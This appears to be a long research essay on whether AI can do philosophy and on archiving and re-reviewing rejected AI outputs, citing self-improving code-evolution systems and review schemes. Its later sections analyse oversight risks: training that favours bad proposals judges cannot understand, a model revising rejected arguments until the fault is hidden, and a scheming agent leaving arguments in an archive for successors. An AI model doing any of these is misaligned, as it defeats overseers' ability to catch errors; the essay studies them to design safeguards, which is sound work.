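Bentham's Bulldog argues that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it, since it is easier to know that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit does very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. One reader of the Forethought essay commented that this premise was not at all obvious.

The Parfit example is subject to selection bias. Nobody can name a great philosopher whom everyone has failed to recognise, so any list of great philosophers will suggest that people are good at recognising them. The example is also about recognising skill, and philosophers can agree that Parfit was brilliant while disagreeing about whether his conclusions are true. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that philosophers have long been sceptical about relying on expert testimony to settle philosophical questions, and that critics cite the lack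 of consensus on core questions as a sign that philosophy makes no progress. If skill were a reliable sign of truth, philosophers would have good reason to defer to the most skilful among them.

Bentham's Bulldog wants graders to mark competence rather than agreement. This would protect an argument that uses familiar tools to reach an unpopular conclusion, since a utilitarian can give high marks to a good Kantian essay. But a grader's standard of competence can itself depend on a philosophical theory. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century held that a statement was meaningless if it was neither true by logic nor open to verification, so a positivist who graded a metaphysics essay purely for skill would still have marked it as nonsense. Bentham's Bulldog cites positivism as a view that serious philosophers once held and that philosophers now plausibly know to be false.

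The rule also makes an exception for sufficiently wrong answers, such as that the Earth is flat, which count as evidence of bad reasoning. This is sensible for a flat Earth, but for philosophical conclusions it lets the grader's agreement affect the grade again, exactly when the conclusion is strangest. Bentham's Bulldog also allows that the ideal Kantian may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case graders might never converge, however skilled they become.

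There is little direct evidence about how philosophers grade AI philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog places current models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates, but that is one person's impression. In a small informal test, a blogger asked Claude for three new impossibility proofs in ethics, each showing that certain reasonable-looking principles can't all hold. The blogger found one somewhat interesting and two uninteresting. Of those two, one depended entirely on a definition and the other was a special case of a result that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. A commenter found that the more interesting proof included a principle it never used.

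Nobody graded these three proofs blind, the sample is tiny, and a model that reasoned for longer might have done better. But all three had passed the blogger's quick check for correctness. The blogger was disappointed because they weren't worth having, and a formal check can't establish whether a proof is worthwhile.

AI has shown more promise as a grader of routine work. Braham had Claude write a marking scheme from his lectures and mark 49 answers to one question in his ethics exam. He concluded that Claude had done better than he had, because he had missed points, marked inconsistently and been lenient towards elegant handwriting. The answers were about 30 words long and covered material he had taught, so this result is weak evidence about grading work beyond the grader's own level.

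### Choosing a way of reasoning by its results

*Can AI do philosophy?* also describes a plan by Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman predicted that advanced AI would extend expert advice to fields that people now regard as matters of subjective judgement, including history, foreign affairs and philosophy. For philosophy, developers would begin with several extremely capable AI systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", or set of principles for reasoning. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they conflict with intuition. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put philosophical questions to the most accurate ones.

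An argument that no philosopher can appreciate has a better chance here than on the ladder, because nobody's opinion of it affects which system wins. Suppose the system that prefers simple theories wins and reasons its way to the argument. People then hear it from a source that has earned some trust, but they may still reject it if they keep a veto over conclusions that seem absurd. If they give up the veto, they also accept any mistakes the system makes outside the subjects of its tests.

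The tests may also favour a system that is too dismissive for philosophy. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 strange claims is true in the tested subjects, but one in 10 is true in philosophy. A system that learns to give every strange claim a 1% chance of being true will score well on the tests but greatly underestimate strange claims in philosophy. Polanyi's defence of scientific authority has the same limit, because a presumption against strange claims is only as reliable as the track record it is based on.

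Two AI systems could score the same on every checkable question and still disagree about how much a moral intuition should count, because no experiment's result depends on the answer. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, and suggests combining the views of the best systems to reduce the effect of any one system's quirks.

A reader of the essay argued that people should think carefully about how philosophy differs from checkable subjects and adjust for the differences. Bentham's Bulldog agreed to add philosophical test questions whose answers people are confident about. The reader objected that people would still need a way to decide which answers to count as right. The added questions could also penalise unrecognised advances, because they bring current opinion back into the test. If positivists had written them, a system would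 have lost marks for taking metaphysics seriously.

Another reader disputed the idea that philosophy proceeds by pure thought. People believe that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the edge of the observable universe, although nobody can check, because well-tested physics gives no reason to think otherwise. Shulman's plan should work best for ideas that, like this one, can be supported by their connection to things people have tested. Ideas that are premature in Stent's sense have no such connection.

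Dai told Shulman that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for science and philosophy, since people seem to make progress in them by different means. Somebody suggested that both might depend on intelligence and careful thinking. Dai replied that cryptographers are intelligent and think carefully, yet most of them are not particularly good philosophers. This is one person's observation, and interest in philosophy may explain much of the difference, but it suggests that success on checkable questions could be a poor guide to philosophical ability.

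### If a question has no single right answer

The ladder and Shulman's plan both work best if there is a true answer that judges might miss. Carlsmith doubts that every philosophical question has one, especially in ethics. He describes philosophy partly as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, for example when we ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and he thinks there may be no uniquely correct way to do this. People might still care a lot that an AI extends concepts as they would on reflection, so he writes about "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy.

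On this view, an overseer who rejects a well-argued but alien system of ethics may not be making a mistake. A false rejection would be one the overseer would withdraw after enough reflection, as people sometimes decide that eating meat is wrong after years of thinking it was fine.

It is hard to tell whether an overseer's reflection is their own when a very capable AI takes part in it. Carlsmith imagines an AI that knows people's answer to a question will depend on how it presents the question. It can't ask them which presentation is fair, because their reply would also depend on how it asked. If such an AI persuades an overseer to accept an idea they once rejected, the change of mind doesn't prove that the rejection was wrong.

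## Keeping rejected work and reviewing it later

An overseer who changes their mind about a rejected idea years later can use it only if someone still has it, and a model's rejected output has no author to remember it. Storing these outputs costs almost nothing. The harder tasks are recording enough information for a later reader to use them and deciding which ones deserve another reading.

### What to store

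*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write programs and try to improve them. The system's archive records every program the agents submit, including those that fail, with the source code, the test result and the agent's own description. An archive of ideas needs similar contents, plus the date, the prompt and the version of the model. With the prompt and a copy of the model, a researcher can generate ideas related to a promising one. Without that copy, this may be impossible later if training on the judge's verdicts has made newer versions less likely to produce similar ideas.

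The judge should also record the reason for the rejection. A low score or the word "implausible" is little help, because a later reader can't tell what would have to change. It is better to name the obstacle, since the reason to review the idea again depends on what kind of obstacle it was.

| Reason on file | What should prompt a second look |
|---|---|
| It contradicts an accepted belief, which the judge names | New evidence about that belief |
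| Nobody can test it yet | A new instrument, dataset or system to test it on |
| The judge can't follow it | A stronger judge, or a clearer statement of the idea |
| Somebody seems to have published it | A closer reading that finds no matching paper |
| It contains a specific error | An answer to that error |

A judge in 1944 might have rejected Avery's result because DNA seemed too repetitive to carry hereditary information. If the judge had recorded that reason, anyone who searched the archive after Chargaff's measurements cast doubt on it would have found a result worth reviewing again.

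A specific reason for rejection may also help a model repair the idea. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, had small models revise their own instructions after seeing a question they had got wrong. One model, Qwen3-4B, fixed that question 20 percentage points more often than when it saw a different failure of the same kind. A second model gained 7 points, which could be chance. Fixing the question often didn't improve accuracy on new questions, so an idea revised to answer the recorded objection isn't necessarily better.

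### When to look again, and who looks

When a new result changes a belief, reviewers only have to search the recorded obstacles for that belief, so they have very little to read. But this works only if the judge identified the obstacle correctly. A judge who lacks the right concept may record a precise idea as "vague", and no later discovery will match that entry.

A stronger model is a reason to reread all the rejected work. Reading a random sample also helps, because it can turn up ideas that nobody had a reason to reopen and lets the overseer estimate how many advances the judge rejects. The estimate is rough when advances are rare. In the example of a thousand outputs, the judge rejected 898, of which 7 were advances. A reader who samples 100 of the 898 will find none of the 7 about 44% of the time, even if they recognise every advance they read. Finding no advances in a sample of that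 size is therefore weak evidence that the judge rejects none.

A model from another developer or a specialist from a neighbouring field is a better choice for the second review than a copy of the first judge, which would mostly repeat its verdicts. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in citation data that highly novel papers had their greatest impact in other fields.

Reviewers should probably not know the first verdict when they start. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* found that earlier opinions sway model judges, and they probably sway people too. Hiding the verdict loses little information, since the first judge's rejection barely changed an output's chance of being an advance. The recorded reason may be more useful than the verdict, because it may point to a real mistake that the reviewer would miss. So a reviewer could write down a verdict first, then read the old reason and decide whether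 it still holds.

A reviewer who knows that every item was rejected before can guess the first verdict even if it is hidden. The overseer can prevent this by mixing in some outputs that passed. The overseer can also add a few ideas published after the reviewer's training data ended, as in time-split evaluation. A reviewer who rejects those has the same problem as the first judge.

### A second review of the 898 rejects

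Suppose a better judge reviews the rejects and flags 70% of the 7 missed advances and 2% of the other 891 items. It flags about 23 items in total, about 5 of them advances. The first review kept 3 of the 10 advances, so the two reviews together keep about 8.

The gain from reviewing rejected work depends almost entirely on the second judge. One possible second judge is no more skilled than the first but has different blind spots, so it passes 30% of the missed advances and 10% of the other rejected work. Another is strict and shares the first judge's blind spots.

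| Second judge | Advances flagged | Others flagged | Advances as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better judge | 4.9 | 17.8 | 22% |
| Equal skill, different blind spots | 2.1 | 89.1 | 2.3% |
| Strict, same blind spots | 0 | 17.8 | 0% |

The strict judge's pile and the better judge's both contain about 20 items, so the overseer can tell which judge they have only by trying the items out.

In the earlier example, an advance is worth 100 units and a trial takes 2. With those values, trying the better judge's 23 items takes about 45 units and yields about 490. The review is worth doing if reading one reject takes less than about half a unit, or a quarter of a trial. If reading an idea properly takes as much work as testing it, the review uses more than it yields.

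A 22% chance of being an advance is well above the 2% that justified a trial but well below the 75% that justified relying on an idea, so a second review should lead to a trial and never straight to acceptance. A conceptual idea can be tried only through more argument by a fallible judge. The threshold for such ideas in the earlier example was about 53%, so none of the 23 would qualify. An overseer could still have somebody develop them further without relying on them.

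### Search programs that keep weak candidates

Engineers who use computers to evolve designs have long had to decide what to do with poor ones. The usual program makes small changes to its best design and keeps any improvement. It gets stuck when every small change makes the design worse, even if a much better design lies a few changes away.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced MAP-Elites, a search method that avoids some of these traps. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and the program divides their possible values into a grid of cells. At each step, the program picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the design there, and measures the copy's height, weight and speed. The copy goes into the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower design. A tall, heavy robot can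 therefore survive even if it is slower than most short ones, and an altered copy of it may turn out to be the fastest short robot so far. Mouret and Clune reported that the best design MAP-Elites found was often better than the best from ordinary search, though they described their data as preliminary. MAP-Elites still discards designs, since each cell holds only one.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this thinking to AI agents that rewrite their own code. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, has it modify itself, and tests the new version on programming tasks. The archive keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, however badly it scores.

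The chance of picking an agent with score s and c working children is proportional to

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks gets a weight of 0.5 while it has no children, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. The weaker agent is thus about a tenth as likely to have a turn, and after the stronger one has had nine or ten children they are about even. No archived agent's chance ever reaches zero.

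The best agent solved 50% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, compared with 20% for the first agent. The scores are low by current standards because the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

### Testing the systems without their archives

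Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent. It started at 20% and never got above 23.3%. They concluded that the archive was essential.

The version without an archive also has no selection by score, as He points out, because each working child replaces its parent even if it is worse. A typical modification in the main run fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. Simulations with modifications that had no effect on average, and the same amount of variation and noise as the real runs, gave a median best score of 51% with the archive and 24% without, compared with 50% and 23% in the real runs. Selection among a stock of more or less random changes is therefore enough to explain the gap. The simulations took their settings from the same runs, so they don't rule out that weak agents helped too.

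The missing test is a run that always continues from the best agent so far. If such a run also reached 50%, the weak agents would have contributed nothing. The two drops in score among the best agent's ancestors can't show whether weak agents helped, because the system tested each agent only once and He's figures suggest that luck alone could move a score by about three points.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor, has the same gap in its evidence. Its system can rewrite the procedure it uses to make modifications. In five runs with the archive, the median score was 0.710 for reviewing papers and 0.372 for designing the rewards that train a simulated robot. In five runs without it, the medians were 0.0 and 0.116. But the version without an archive again replaced each agent with its child, whatever the child's score. The first agent scored zero on paper review because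 it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement on that task came from learning the right one.

The paper-review agents also have a drawback as second reviewers. They were scored on how often they correctly predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper, so the archive helped produce agents that agree with human reviewers. Such agents would probably miss whatever those reviewers miss.

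*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, which has a database meant to "optimally resurface previously explored ideas in future generations". The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that needs 49. The program behind the matrix results took 15 successive changes to develop. When the team removed the database and gave the model the same starting program every time, results were worse on both problems they tried. This is good evidence for building on earlier work, but the test removed strong programs as well as weak ones, so it doesn't show whether keeping the weak ones helped.

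The database also discards programs, at least in the open-source imitation OpenEvolve. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), OpenEvolve sorts programs into a grid, as MAP-Elites does, and keeps only the top scorer in each cell. *CodeEvolve* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the grid matters. Its tests of separate components found MAP-Elites "clearly necessary" for beating AlphaEvolve's results. CodeEvolve also runs several populations side by side, and it did worse when the populations swapped programs too often, because they became alike.

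Other results suggest that a simple memory does nearly as well. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave three methods $20 each on nine mathematical problems. One was ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system with an archive. Another had a model write programs, showed it a random selection of those that had run without error, regardless of score, and asked for more. This method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and a third method with no memory did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, keeping earlier work seems to help a little, and choosing cleverly among it seems to matter less than ShinkaEvolve's designers hoped.

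Most of what these systems keep never proves useful. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 steps each. A typical winning program was six generations from the start on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming tasks, so most steps went into branches that did not produce the winning program. About 30% of the lines of code the models added exactly matched lines they had deleted earlier in the run. Some of those lines may have been worth restoring, or the models may have been repeating themselves without making progress. An archive of ideas would need to detect such repeats, or its reviewers would read the same rejected proposal many times.

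### Ideas that have no score

Mouret and Clune's grid suggests comparing each idea only with others of its kind. If an overseer sorts 1,000 proposals into 50 kinds of approach and keeps the best few of each, an unfamiliar approach no longer has to look as convincing as a familiar one. A proposal that is the only one of its kind is kept whatever its merits. However, somebody has to choose the kinds, and a proposal built on a new concept may be grouped with ordinary ones that it resembles only superficially.

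The Darwin Gödel Machine also suggests giving every stored idea some small chance of further work. The designers of its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, noticed that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how much its descendants will improve, so their system judges an agent by its descendants' results (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). An overseer could treat ideas the same way, by having several agents work on a rejected idea for a day and looking at what they produce. It is still unclear how best to choose which agents to develop. A more recent system, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), improved an agent from 68.3% to 78.3% where the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3% with the same budget, but the test had 60 tasks, so the two results differ by only three tasks.

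Judging an idea by the ideas it leads to works when those later ideas can be tested. An odd theory of adsorption could prove useful by leading to a correct prediction about charcoal at 250 kelvin. But if a new notion of what an AI's "goals" are leads only to further arguments, someone has to judge those too, and the overseer is no better off. All the evidence above comes from systems with an automated evaluator, and Novikov and colleagues call the need for one AlphaEvolve's main limitation. In those systems, a weak candidate proves useful when a descendant scores well, usually within days, but a conceptual idea that looks weak may have sound descendants that also look weak.

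These archives also can't contain one kind of advance, a better formulation of the problem itself. Gideoni and colleagues tried a new formulation of one of the nine problems, which asks for the lowest possible value of a certain quantity. Searching with the old formulation had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With a formulation that covered a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The new formulation was the most valuable idea, and people had to supply it. No program in the archive could have scored well for proposing it, because the programs were searching for better answers to a fixed question.

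### Doubtful work in training

An archive preserves rejected ideas, but the model may still learn from the rejections to stop producing such ideas. Developers could reduce this risk by leaving outputs that overseers are unsure about unlabelled, so that training neither rewards nor penalises them.

Suppose half of a model's outputs take a familiar approach and half take an unfamiliar one. The judge approves 30% of the familiar outputs, is sure that 40% are bad and can't decide about the other 30%. It approves 10% of the unfamiliar ones, is sure that 20% are bad and can't decide about the other 70%. Approved outputs get a reward of 1 and those judged bad get −1.

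Under Falahati and colleagues' formula, unfamiliar work falls from 50% of the output to 36% in one round if developers treat doubt as rejection, but only to 45% if they give doubtful outputs a reward of zero. It still falls because the judge approves more of the familiar outputs, and training makes those more common. Leaving doubtful work unlabelled therefore slows the decline, but it makes no difference if developers retrain only on outputs that pass, because unlabelled and rejected outputs are both left out of the training data.

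This remedy also gives the model an incentive to be obscure. A bad proposal earns −1 if the judge recognises it as bad and 0 if the judge can't understand it, so over many rounds training would favour bad proposals that nobody can understand. A small penalty when the judge is undecided, say −0.2, would weaken that incentive but bring back some of the drift. It is probably better to limit how many outputs a judge can leave undecided, and to archive those outputs with a note on what made them hard to judge.

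### Lotteries and lone supporters

Some research funders choose among proposals by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done so for its Explorer grants since 2013. A proposal that looks strange has the same chance in a lottery as any other, so a lottery seems a natural remedy for premature dismissal.

When only a few ideas can be tried, choosing them at random finds fewer advances than a fairly good judge does, but more than a prejudiced one.

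Funders generally hold the draw among proposals that have met some standard, as the council in New Zealand does. This makes sense when reviewers can recognise weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, which is roughly what the studies of peer review found. But the draw doesn't help an idea that reviewers reject at the first check because they lack the concepts to appreciate it.

Another approach lets one enthusiastic reviewer approve a proposal over the others' objections. Denmark's Villum Foundation, for instance, has given reviewers a "golden ticket" for this purpose. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are advances, and five judges read them all, each passing 30% of the advances and 10% of the rest, with independent errors. If an output needs three votes, the panel keeps about 10 outputs, including 1.6 of the advances on average. If it needs only one, the panel keeps about 414, including 8.3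 of the advances.

Limiting each judge to a few tickets is a reasonable compromise, because it makes judges reserve them for the ideas they feel most strongly about. With four tickets each, the five judges would put forward at most 20 ideas. The number of advances among those would depend on whether judges feel more strongly about sound ideas than about merely exciting ones, and there is little reason to assume they do for AI-written proposals. Five copies of one model also wouldn't be five independent judges. And the rule, like any mixed panel, can't rescue an idea that no judge supports.

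### Teaching experts the machine's concepts

AI could teach judges the concepts they lack, instead of changing how they vote. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

The team looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the program on example positions and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in other positions involving the same concept. They counted a concept as new if AlphaZero's own games expressed it better than human games did.

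Four leading grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles that illustrated a concept, and finally solved new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better on the last set than on the first. Four players are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts rather than from practising on unusual puzzles, but the result suggests that experts can learn to use ideas that people hadn't developed for themselves.

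Learning the concept is probably the most attractive remedy for an overseer, who can then recognise every idea that depends on it, in the archive and in future. But the grandmasters had a strong reason to make the effort to learn from AlphaZero. It had beaten the best chess programs, so they could assume that its strange moves had a point. An alignment researcher can't assume the same about a strange argument.

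A chess player who has learned a false concept will choose bad moves, and an engine can show that they are bad. A person who has learned a misleading framework in philosophy may feel just as the grandmasters did, with puzzling cases suddenly making sense. Something like the study's first filter might help separate sound concepts from misleading ones. Developers could teach a new concept to a weaker model and see whether the model then does better on related questions with known answers. A concept that improves forecasts of how AI systems behave in experiments deserves some attention, even if it is mainly useful for questions nobody can check. Many sound concepts would fail this test because they have no bearing on anything checkable.

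### Reviewers' time

Scientists already have more hypotheses than they can test, so adding old rejects to their work needs some justification. A model can do the first reading. At about $4 an hour, the rate for Anthropic's August agents, a model that spent six minutes on each of the 898 rejects would cost about $360.

The larger burden is on the people who examine what the model flags. If a laboratory archived one such batch a month, a full rereading at the end of the year would take about $4,300 of model time and flag about 270 items. At an hour each, examining them would take an expert nearly seven weeks. An expert who can spare only one week should start with ideas whose recorded obstacle has since disappeared, because there is a reason to expect a different verdict on those.

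Repeatedly reviewing the same rejected work is a poor use of time. Suppose the better judge's mistakes are random, so each new reading gives every remaining item another chance.

| Rereading | Advances flagged | Others flagged | Advances as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.9 | 17.8 | 22% |
| Second | 1.5 | 17.5 | 8% |
| Third | 0.4 | 17.1 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 16.8 | 0.8% |

By the fourth reading, a flagged item has less than a 2% chance of being an advance and is no longer worth a trial. Real mistakes are partly systematic, so this chance would probably fall faster. An overseer should stop after one or two readings and wait for a better judge or new evidence.

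### Persuasive errors

The table also shows that an archive gives bad ideas more chances to be accepted. Four readings flag about 69 unsound items, all of which an earlier judge had rejected. This is the most serious objection to keeping an archive of safety arguments, because accepting an unsound one could be catastrophic.

The risk that a second review will accept persuasive errors is smaller than it looks, because the most persuasive errors are mostly not in the archive. The hard-to-notice errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about pass the first review, and the archive mainly holds outputs in which the first judge saw a real or apparent fault. The risk is greater if the second judge has been trained on people's approval for longer than the first, since it may be worse at noticing some faults. It is also greater if the model can revise a rejected argument and resubmit it until it passes.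 Revising against the recorded reason for rejection would be an effective way to train a model to hide the fault.

An overseer can limit these risks by keeping the original text fixed and requiring any reviewer who reopens an item to explain what was wrong with the reason for rejecting it. Without that explanation, the reviewer's enthusiasm should count for little. If the reviewer is a later version of the model that wrote the item, someone else should confirm the verdict. Bowkis and colleagues' plan assumes that the first agent isn't scheming, but a scheming agent could easily use an archive that its successors read to leave arguments for them.

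### Something that resembles any discovery

A large enough archive of rejected proposals will nearly always contain one that resembles a later breakthrough. Somebody will find it after the breakthrough and conclude that the judge made a terrible mistake, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence of that.

In a study of novelty filters by Liu and colleagues, 407 of 3,000 quick ideas were later published by somebody in some form. The ideas came from 30 starting papers, a hundred from each, and 26 of those papers produced at least one idea that was later published. If the 898 rejects in the example matched later work at the same rate, about 122 of them would look vindicated, though only 7 were advances.

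It is also easy to see a resemblance when looking for one. Mao's model judge matched some astronomy questions even to papers retrieved for a different question. A fair test of an archive would therefore repeat the search with unrelated discoveries and subtract those matches from the original count.

An even fairer measure is whether reviewers picked out the right items before the discovery. At the rate in Liu and colleagues' study, about 3 of the 23 items that the better judge flagged would resemble later work by chance. The archive has been useful if many more than 3 do, and if the flagged items resemble later work more often than the 875 that stayed in the pile. To find out, the overseer has to date each flag when the reviewer makes it and keep tracking the items that nobody flagged.
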